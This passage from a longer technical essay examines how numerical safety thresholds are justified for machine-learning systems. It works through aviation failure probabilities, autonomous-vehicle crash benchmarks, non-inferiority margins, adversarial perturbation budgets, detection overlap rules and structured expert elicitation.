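The FAA traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority considered the probability of a severe accident to be on the order of one in a million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking this total directly would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed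 instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, except that it attributes the first two figures to historical evidence and acknowledges that 100 was chosen "arbitrarily".

| Step | Value | What supports it |
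|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Accident history, to the nearest power of ten |
| Share due to systems | 10% | Accident history, roughly estimated |
| Limit for all systems together | 10⁻⁷ per hour | The judgement that new designs should be no worse |
| Catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Convention of equal shares |

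Only the first two rows contain data, and neither regulator gives the accident counts behind them. If systems had caused 20% of accidents, the same steps would give 2 × 10⁻⁹. If aircraft had 250 catastrophic failure conditions, the result would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA treats a calculated probability within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so a manufacturer with a result of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ can comply. If all 100 conditions had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, their total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the limit from which the derivation started.

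The FAA now gives a different reason for keeping the threshold. It says the values are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of experience therefore support the threshold, whether or not the figure of 100 failure conditions was sound.

This is a stronger argument than the original derivation, but it supports a whole package of rules and not the number alone.

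The most important of those rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that even extensive service experience without a failure "can never be enough" to rule that failure out. The FAA adds that a calculated probability that meets 10⁻⁹ is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. Past experience can therefore overturn a calculated probability much more easily than it can replace one.

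A developer who adopts the 10⁻⁹ threshold for a neural network may not adopt the fail-safe design that went with it. If nothing but the network prevents an accident, one wrong output can be catastrophic, and the good record of fail-safe aircraft is no evidence about such a design. Adding a second copy of the same network wouldn't help, because both copies would misread the same image.

According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, EASA also planned to apply the limit of 10⁻⁹ per failure condition to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. The assumption of 100 failure conditions concerned large conventional aircraft. If an electric aircraft had only 30, the same limit on each would hold the total to 3 × 10⁻⁸. That stricter total may be a good idea over a city, but it doesn't follow from the accident history of airliners.

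The objective of 10⁻³ in Pai's calculation is at the lenient end of this kind of scale. For large aeroplanes, the FAA gives 10⁻³ for minor failures only as a reference. Manufacturers don't have to calculate whether they meet it, because the FAA regards ordinary industry practice as sufficient. Pai's figure comes from the guidance for small aeroplanes, but if its history is similar, his limit of 0.124 is stated to three digits even though it is based on a figure that is accurate only to about one power of ten.

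### Human drivers as the reference

Developers of self-driving cars can compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, does this for 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. It covers 11 crash types and uses human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

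Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

If a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a human driver, the threshold is the human crash rate, which depends heavily on where people drive. Waymo's published human benchmark for crashes with serious or worse injuries is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix, 0.15 in Los Angeles and 0.39 in San Francisco. The benchmark for all its locations combined is 0.21. A fleet with a rate of 0.20 in every city would meet the combined threshold, but its rate in Phoenix would be twice the human benchmark there.

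The vehicle matters too, because drivers crash less in new cars with automatic braking than in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo's claims are the same in both comparisons, so the differences come from the benchmarks. Its property-damage claims were 12% of the first benchmark and 14% of the second, which puts the second about 14% below the first (0.12/0.14 ≈ 0.86). The same calculation for injury claims puts it about 20% lower (0.08/0.10), subject to rounding error. A developer who must match drivers of new cars therefore faces a noticeably stricter threshold than one who must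 match drivers in general.

Reporting rules can also affect the comparison. US regulators require operators of automated cars to report crashes too minor for most people to call the police, while the human figures come from police reports. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles and the police hear of 3. An automated fleet that reports all of its 4 crashes per million miles fails against the raw benchmark of 3 but passes against the corrected benchmark of 5. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In an earlier Waymo comparison over 7.1 million miles, which Jang also cites, the reduction was 55% for police-reported crashes and 80% for crashes with a reported injury.

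Researchers often try to make automated and human-driven vehicles comparable by counting only crashes above some level of severity, such as those in which a vehicle needed a tow. Jang shows that tows can be a misleading measure of severity. In 791 of the 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes he examined, only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. He attributes the difference to operators collecting cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. Same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones when he counted any tow as a sign of severity, but the ratio fell to 0.34 when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

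About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28% of the automated crashes he compared and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the automated figure rose to 44% when he counted only cars with a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap. Whether to correct for them depends on the purpose of the threshold. Empty cars reduce harm to people, so a threshold meant to limit that harm should include them, but they also make the car's driving look better than it is, so a threshold meant to test driving should correct for them.

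Jang's paper is a single-author preprint. A language model classified the crashes, with about 74% overall accuracy on crash type, although the tow and passenger figures come from structured fields in the reports. None of these corrections seems likely to erase a reduction of 85%. But they would easily decide the verdict on a fleet 10% safer than human drivers, which is the kind of case a threshold is meant to settle.

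### At least as good, on average

The aviation derivation uses a general rule that new designs should be no worse than old ones. French railway engineers call this rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". The rule is attractive because nobody has to decide in the abstract how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can also make the standard stricter by choosing a better reference, as British law does with its careful and competent driver.

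The objection is that a system can be no worse overall and still be worse for one group. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of adults and 1% of children, and a tenth of the pedestrians are children. Its successor misses 0.6% of adults and 4.6% of children. The overall miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 4.6% = 1%, so the successor passes, although it misses children more than four times as often. The adults' gain gives the children's parents no reason to accept this.

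If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, FAA guidance doesn't let the manufacturer average the risk over the hours in which it doesn't matter. For example, a landing system might fail catastrophically with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, on ten-hour flights. Dividing by ten would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA has the manufacturer divide by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, more than three times the limit.

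The corresponding remedy for a learned model is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a new detector is exactly as good as the old one in ten groups, and the test for each group has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that it is worse. If the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the developer will reject a detector that is no worse than the old one. Larger samples don't reduce this chance if the false-alarm rate of each test stays at 5%. The developer can lower that rate, but then needs more data to catch a real deterioration, and data on small groups are usually scarce.

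### How much worse is acceptable?

No finite test can show that two systems are exactly equal, so a developer who wants to show that a new system is "no worse" must set a non-inferiority margin, the amount by which it may be worse and still pass. The method comes from drug trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains it in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

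The FDA distinguishes two margins, M1 and M2. M1 is the whole benefit that the established drug can be assumed to have over a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the established one by more than M1 might be no better than a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of benefit, and it can't exceed M1. Suppose earlier trials showed that the established drug saves between 10 and 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does. The cautious value of M1 is then 10. If doctors insist on keeping at least half of that benefit, M2 is 5, and the new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies below 5. M1 is based on data, but M2 also depends on a judgement about how much benefit patients should give up for another advantage, such as fewer side effects.

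The calculation also assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. This is the premise of equal use again, and it can fail if, for example, other treatments have improved since then.

The same reasoning applies to a model that screens for a disease. If specialists detect 90% of cases and the margin is 5 percentage points, the target threshold for the model's sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) is 85%. To justify the margin, the developer can consider what would happen without screening. Suppose patients would notice 70% of cases themselves in time for treatment. Screening by specialists then adds 20 points, and a model at the threshold keeps 15 of them, or three-quarters of the benefit. Someone still has to decide whether three-quarters is enough, but patients and doctors can discuss that more easily than a 5-point margin on its own.

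However, the specialists' sensitivity is uncertain. If it could be anything from 86% to 94%, the threshold could be anything from 81% to 89%.

| Specialists' true sensitivity | Threshold with a 5-point margin | Model with 86% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 81% | passes |
| 90% | 85% | passes |
| 94% | 89% | fails |

The range of possible thresholds is 8 points wide, so uncertainty about the specialists matters more than the margin everyone is likely to argue about. A study of about 216 patients with the disease would give an interval this wide. Narrowing it to one point on either side would take about 3,460 such patients. A developer who can't get more data and wants to be cautious should use 89%, which keeps the model within 5 points of the specialists even if their true performance is at the top of the interval.

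It is often better to test the model and the specialists on the same patients than to set a fixed threshold. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with the disease, the specialists catch 50 whom the model misses, and the model catches 30 whom the specialists miss. The model's sensitivity is then 2 points lower. Because the patients are the same, only the 80 disagreements contribute to the uncertainty, and the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 points. If a loss of up to 5 points is allowed, the model passes, even though the test shows fairly clearly that it is worse than the specialists. This is acceptable if the model brings screening to people who would otherwise have none, but much harder to defend for a road-sign classifier that replaces an older one and offers drivers no other benefit.

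Margins can also accumulate. If a model with 85% sensitivity becomes the reference for its successor, the next threshold is 80%, and the one after that is 75%. Each step satisfies the rule, but after four steps the screening detects no more cases than patients would have noticed by themselves. Trial statisticians call this drift "biocreep". A developer can prevent it by comparing every new version with the original specialists, as long as specialists' performance continues to be measured.

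## When does industry consensus justify a threshold?

Many developers lack the data to compare their systems with specialists or human drivers. They can instead adopt a threshold that the field already uses and cite industry consensus as the reason. Sometimes a group has considered the evidence and agreed on that number, as the committees behind formal standards do. But in machine learning, often someone picked the number for one paper and later papers copied it.

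A copied number is still useful because it makes results comparable and keeps developers from choosing a target to suit their own model. In the earlier example with ten pictures, model A had a minimum perturbation size of 0.5 on two pictures and 6 on the other eight, while model B had 3 on all ten. Model A looked better at ε = 4 and model B at ε = 1, so without a shared ε, each developer could choose the value that favored their own model.

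The benefits of a shared threshold would remain if the field had settled on a value twice as large, so they don't show that the value is safe for a car or a clinic. Wide use adds little evidence of safety, because if 500 papers took their threshold from the same earlier paper, they represent one decision. A group's agreement can be better evidence, provided its members considered what would happen to patients or passengers if the threshold were too lax, but it covers only the use they had in mind.

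### Customary perturbation budgets

Robustness tests customarily allow each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by at most 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs of a thousand kinds of object). These limits are perturbation budgets in the L∞ norm. The MNIST limit is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit.

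The values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 spread with a training method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017. They trained classifiers on adversarial images and needed a fixed perturbation budget for each dataset. They were studying how to make a classifier more robust, not how robust a product should be. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 for MNIST in 2014.

Adversarial changes are usually given a small budget so that people can't see them. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, explain that "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously, so they use the most popular alternative, a bound in the largest-coordinate norm. They concede that such distances don't adequately measure how similar two pictures look. The budget therefore implies a claim about what people can see, which would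 need an experiment to support it.

Other arguments narrow the range of reasonable budgets but don't justify a specific value. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. That supports a budget of about 1/255, but not 8/255. On MNIST, most pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two can undo almost any change smaller than 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn the whole picture a uniform grey. A sensible budget for MNIST must therefore be below 0.5, but both 0.3 and 0.4 meet that condition.

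A fixed budget can also hide differences between models. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers usually test a defence at the same budget they used to train it. The convention stops developers from fitting the target to the model, but they can still fit the model to the target. A classifier trained at 8/255 might do badly at 12/255, and a test at 8/255 alone wouldn't reveal this. Bouniot and colleagues propose averaging the accuracy over a range of budgets instead:

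AUAC = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε,

where Acc(ε) is the robust accuracy at ε and AUAC stands for "area under the accuracy curve". The result equals the mean of the minimum perturbation sizes, with every value above ε_max reduced to ε_max, divided by ε_max.

With ε_max = 2, model A scores 0.85 and model B scores 1. With ε_max = 4, A scores 0.825 and B scores 0.75, so the ranking still depends on the choice of ε_max. Bouniot and colleagues use two upper limits, 16/255 and 30/255. They consider changes above 16/255 visible, and think that a person would no longer recognise the object above 30/255. They illustrate both limits with sample pictures, which are weak evidence but give critics something to check.

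Researchers continue to use the customary values. The 2025 study of traffic signs described earlier used 0.03, or 8/255 rounded. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, apply 4/255 to medical images and call it "commonly used for image data", citing RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models. This is reasonable because they want to separate the patterns in an image that survive tiny changes from those that don't. Under attack at 4/255, their ordinary classifiers got almost every image wrong, while those trained against such attacks reached 57–74% accuracy.

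A hospital that adopted 4/255 as a safety target would find it harder to defend. Software turns a CT scan into grey levels by selecting a range of tissue densities to display. If the range is 400 units wide, a change of 4/255 is about 6 units. If it is 1,500 units wide, as it might be for lungs, the same change is about 24 units. The hospital would also have to consider that training for robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. On microscope images of tissue, the robust training used by Mouton and colleagues reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised accuracy on artificially degraded images from 24.89% to 45.78%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which images the hospital expects, not on the custom of using 4/255.

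A customary perturbation budget also does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous errors. Zhang and Evans let the developer list the misclassifications that matter, such as labeling a malicious program harmless, and count only those. Suppose an attacker with the customary budget of 8/255 can make a classifier misread 30% of stop signs, but can make it misread only 2% as speed limit signs. If the developer allows 5% errors, the classifier fails when all misreadings count, but passes when only those as speed limit signs count.

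### The 0.5 overlap rule

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Testers customarily count a detection as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) of this box and a reference box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The rule spread with the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2005. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2009) write in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that the competition gave researchers a standard dataset and evaluation procedures and became accepted as the benchmark for object detection. The organisers needed a common rule to rank the entries and were not deciding which detectors were safe enough for road use.

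The usual reason for such a lenient figure is that the reference boxes are imprecise, because people disagree about where a box should end when, for example, a person's limbs are spread. Automatic labels can be imprecise too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A single pixel below a pedestrian's visible arm had probably stretched the reference box, and the IoU with the detector's smaller box was only 0.3.

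Imprecise labels justify some tolerance, but they don't determine how much error a braking system can tolerate. If the detector's box is the same size as the labelled box, with width w, but is shifted sideways by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). The 0.5 rule therefore allows a shift of a third of the width, which is about 17 centimetres for a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide. It also allows a correctly centred box to be 41% too large in both dimensions. The AMLAS example described earlier allows a box to be only 10% too large, which corresponds to an IoU of at least 1/1.1², or 0.83.

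Borg and colleagues set their IoU target at 0.5 after the development team discussed it with the help of visualisations. They preferred IoU to more complex measures because it is easier to interpret, but that does not justify the value of 0.5. The target also affects what counts towards SMIRK's limit of one false positive per thousand images, because a box with too little overlap is a false positive even if it contains part of a pedestrian. In one test where SMIRK also used a filter that rejects unfamiliar objects, all 13 remaining false positives within 80 metres were images of pedestrians with too little overlap. If those pedestrians had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response.

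### How SMIRK got its 93%

SMIRK must also identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Borg and colleagues took this figure from Example 7 in AMLAS, in which a component must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues, who wrote AMLAS, give no reason for 0.93 and say in its introduction that the examples serve only to clarify the guidance.

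Both documents also draw on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). That paper sets three performance requirements for its object detector, none of which is an accuracy percentage. Its 10% limit on oversized boxes applies to the labels in the data, and SMIRK uses it the same way, but AMLAS uses the same words as a requirement on the model.

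Borg and colleagues add that they validated the 93% empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. With its filter running, the detector scored 94.4% on the images reserved for verification. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always began to brake on time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. This shows that 93% is attainable and that a detector slightly better than the requirement works in these scenarios. It doesn't show that 93% is enough, or that 90% would be too low. To find out, the team could run the same scenarios with weakened detectors and see at what score the car starts to hit more pedestrians.

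The metric also changed between the AMLAS example and SMIRK. The example is about identifying people who are present, whereas SMIRK's score divides correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian. Of the 158,066 verification images in that range, 152,186 contain a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score 96.3%. To meet the 93% target, SMIRK therefore has to find 96.6% of the pedestrians. With its filter, it found 98.0%.

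SMIRK therefore did better than its headline score suggests, and Borg and colleagues published the full safety case for others to examine. But a reader who sees 93% in both documents could easily conclude that two teams set the same requirement independently.

### The WHO target for tuberculosis triage

In 2014, after a consensus meeting, the World Health Organization (WHO) published target product profiles for tuberculosis tests, which list the properties that a new test should have. One profile describes a triage test, a cheap first test that determines who needs a more expensive confirmatory one. The triage test should have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears) of at least 70%.

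Because the profile specifies the use, anyone can work out what its numbers mean for patients. Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic and 50 of them have tuberculosis. Using a test that just meets the profile, the clinic sends 45 of the 50 for confirmation, along with 285 people without tuberculosis, and misses 5 patients. It runs 330 expensive confirmatory tests instead of 1,000. A critic can object that five missed patients are too many or that 285 unnecessary tests are too expensive. No one can do a comparable calculation for 8/255, because no use is specified for it.

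Software that reads chest X-rays can serve as a triage test. An evaluator can lower the score at which the software flags an X-ray until it catches 90% of people with the disease, then check whether it still clears 70% of healthy people. A target for sensitivity alone would be useless, because software that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%.

The figures may suit other uses less well. If only 10 people in 1,000 have tuberculosis, the same software flags 9 of them and 297 healthy people, so the clinic runs 34 confirmatory tests for each patient it finds, compared with about 7 before. If a clinic without a confirmatory test treated everyone the software flagged, 285 of the 330 people treated in the first example would be healthy. People who agreed on the figures for triage have not endorsed using them to decide whom to treat without further testing.

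### When agreement carries weight

An agreed threshold deserves more weight if the participants were independent of each other, recorded their reasons, had the same use in mind, and set a date to review the threshold.

AMLAS and the pedestrian-crossing paper share four authors, so a requirement that appears in both has the support of one group of researchers. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, also at Bosch and the University of York, included some of the same researchers. They wrote that demonstrating the performance of perception algorithms for automated driving was "non-trivial" and that no consensus had yet formed. Independence from commercial interests also matters, because manufacturers can easily agree on a value that all their products already meet.

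Recording the reasons for a threshold lets others find mistakes in them. Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away. They reason that a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and losing 20 kilometres per hour every second needs around 50 metres to stop. But that car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 kilometres per hour, so it needs only 25 metres. Fifty metres is the distance it would cover in three seconds without braking. If this is an error, it is on the safe side, because it leaves the car another second and a half to react. They justify their limit of 50 centimetres on position errors only by saying that they judged it a sufficient safety margin, which gives readers little to check.

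A threshold can also be justified for one system but not for a similar one. Gauerhof and colleagues allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one of five consecutive frames, because the next component ignores changes in a single frame. Their camera takes 30 images per second, so a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels less than 3 metres in five frames. SMIRK uses the same limit but takes only 10 images per second, so at its top speed of 70 kilometres per hour the car travels almost 10 metres in five frames.

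SMIRK's written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences stay within this limit, but the table of results allows 3% to exceed it. With the filter running, 2.3% of sequences exceeded the limit on the verification images, which meets the table's threshold but not the written requirement. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the two thresholds differ.

The SMIRK team justified another borrowed number better. SMIRK looks for a pedestrian when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, a value taken from an earlier system with a similar design. The team calculated braking distances at different speeds to check that four seconds suited SMIRK as well. A check like this justifies the threshold in a way that depends much less on who used it before.

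A review date matters because the circumstances behind an agreement change. If the price of the confirmatory test for tuberculosis fell by half, 285 unnecessary tests would cost as much as about 143 did before, and a new meeting might accept a lower specificity to miss fewer patients. No committee reconsiders customary perturbation budgets. An author who abandons 8/255 gives up direct comparison with earlier results, so each author has a reason to keep it even if most would prefer another value. In 2021, Bouniot and colleagues proposed replacing the single budget with a range, but five years later Mouton and colleagues still tested only at 4/255.

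## How can expert judgement be turned into a threshold?

If developers can't find a comparable record or an agreed value that suits the intended use, they can ask domain experts. The obvious question is "What miss rate is acceptable for a braking system that detects pedestrians?" The SMIRK team chose its overlap target in roughly this way, by discussion.

### Two questions in one

To answer that question, experts have to estimate how many people the car will hit at a given miss rate, which is a matter of fact, and also make a value judgement about how many are too many.

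Suppose one engineer believes that each percentage point of misses causes 2 deaths a year across the fleet, and would tolerate 4 deaths a year. Another believes that each point causes 10 deaths, and would tolerate 20. Both would propose a threshold of 2%, even though they differ fivefold on both how many deaths misses cause and how many are tolerable. If the regulator's limit is 4 deaths a year, the first engineer's estimate gives a threshold of 2% and the second's gives 0.4%.

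It is therefore better to set the tolerable harm first and then ask experts only what miss rate would lead to that much harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separates these tasks by having experts estimate risk, which a decision-maker can then compare with a limit set by a regulator or developer. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues) distinguishes the target for a measurement from the performance that safety requires, and calls for a safety case showing that meeting the target implies the required performance. Experts can help establish that link, but the required performance has to come from another source.

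An engineer who knows how cars brake has authority on the factual question, but no special standing to decide how many deaths are tolerable. The pedestrians who bear the risk have a better claim to be heard on that, and a regulator or legislature can be held to account for the answer. The developer's claim is probably the weakest, because a lax limit saves it money. Experts can explain the consequences of each possible limit. But the scoring methods described below work only for the factual question, because nobody can check an expert's answer about tolerable deaths against a true value.

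### Collecting and combining the answers

Structured elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements from experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts read the same briefing and privately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates. This process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity stops the most senior person's rank from swaying the others, although experts may still move towards the middle without hearing a good argument for it. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

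The Sheffield method brings the experts together. They first write down their own judgements, then discuss the differences with a facilitator and agree on one probability distribution. This distribution should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The discussion provides reasons for the result, but the result depends on the facilitator's skill and can hide the disagreement of a minority that gave in.

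Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well, rather than seeking agreement among them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions from their field whose answers only the analyst knows. For each quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

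For N calibration questions, let n_k be the number of true values in bin k and p_k the share that belongs there. The analyst calculates

T = 2 Σₖ n_k ln(n_k / (N p_k)),

where an empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An information score I rewards narrow distributions. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the same questions.

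### Three experts and a braking system

In an invented example, a regulator has set a limit on pedestrian collisions, and three experts estimate the miss rate at which a braking system would reach that limit. Each expert has also answered 20 calibration questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should fall in the four bins.

| Expert | 90% interval (median) | True values per bin | Calibration | Information | Weight |
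|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 2–8% (4%) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Brandt | 3–9% (5%) | 3, 8, 7, 2 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Costa | 0.5–1.5% (1%) | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | about 0 |

Costa's 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time. His high information score can't make up for this, because calibration scores differ by factors of thousands and information scores by much less.

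The developer combines the distributions by taking a weighted average of the probabilities, with each expert's probability spread evenly between the stated values. The threshold is the miss rate at which there is a 5% chance that the system has already reached the collision limit. It is 0.58% with equal weights and 2.0% with calibrated weights, which is about three and a half times as lenient. The combined medians are much closer, at 3.5% and 4.4%. A cautious threshold lies in the lower tail, and with equal weights almost all of that tail comes from Costa.

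The choice of weights therefore matters a lot here. If the developer uses a threshold of 2.0% but equal weights were right, there is a 35% chance that the system is already unsafe. The 5% chance is also a tolerance for harm, so whoever set the collision limit should also choose the 5%.

Averaging the lower ends of the three intervals is simpler, but the resulting threshold of 1.8% has a 34% chance of being unsafe under the equal-weight distribution. This is because averaging treats the experts as if they had agreed on a middle value, when in fact they disagree.

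### Do calibrated weights predict better?

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the weighting schemes on 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. Performance weights came first in 27 when the comparison also included relying on the best expert alone. However, the score was Cooke's own measure, calibration multiplied by information, and the analysts calculated it on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

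Eggstaff and colleagues addressed the second problem in 2014 by setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in Resources, presents the results for 62 studies as clear support for performance weights, though they are still measured on Cooke's score. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared two methods with the plain average of the experts' medians, using data on 530 experts and 580 calibration variables. Taking the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions improved on the plain average by 46%, and using performance weights improved on it by 65%. If these are reductions in error, performance weighting left about a third less error than equal weighting (0.35 against 0.54 of the plain average's error). Most of the gain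 came from combining whole distributions, which a developer can do without calibration questions.

An outside comparison supports Cooke's model less decisively. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested its own Bayesian method on the 45 studies, leaving out each question in turn when setting Cooke's weights. The probability that the new method had the better average score was 0.999 against equal weights but only 0.66 against Cooke's model. Cooke's model therefore did better than equal weights, but it is not clearly the best method available.

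The weights are also uncertain. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that 10 calibration questions are too few. Bolger and Rowe calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Calleo adds that the questions are often related. If ten of the 20 questions in the braking example concerned stopping distances on the same unusually slippery track, a well-calibrated expert could miss all ten for that one reason. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18–21 questions carried about as much information as 11–13 independent ones.

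If the 20 questions provide only as much information as 12, one simple correction is to multiply each T by 12/20. Brandt's calibration score then rises from 0.27 to 0.50, and Costa's from 0.0001 to 0.006. Costa's weight remains below 1%, and the threshold stays within about a tenth of a percentage point of 2.0%. Costa's low weight, which has much effect on the threshold, is therefore fairly certain. The exact split of weight between Ahmed and Brandt is less certain, but it has little effect on the threshold.

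A developer has good reason to test experts and to ask them for distributions instead of single figures. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' single-figure forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts, and shows with simulated data that the average of such forecasts may never settle on a stable value as more are added. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing because, according to Cooke's article in *Resources*, good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

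### From benchmark scores to risk

This problem is harder for developers of general-purpose AI models, because their tests measure a model's abilities, while the harm depends on how people use those abilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the probability that a criminal group succeeds in one step of a cyberattack, creating malware, with the help of an AI model. The experts assumed that a given task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, was the hardest the model could solve. The study measured a task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed to solve it. The experts were told to assume a 25% probability of success without AI.

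The study followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of the Delphi method in which discussion clears up misunderstandings but need not produce consensus. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups, with 15 minutes for each exercise. Their final answers were as follows.

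| Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A argued that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B replied that real malware development is messier than isolated exercises, and that using a model well is itself a rare skill.

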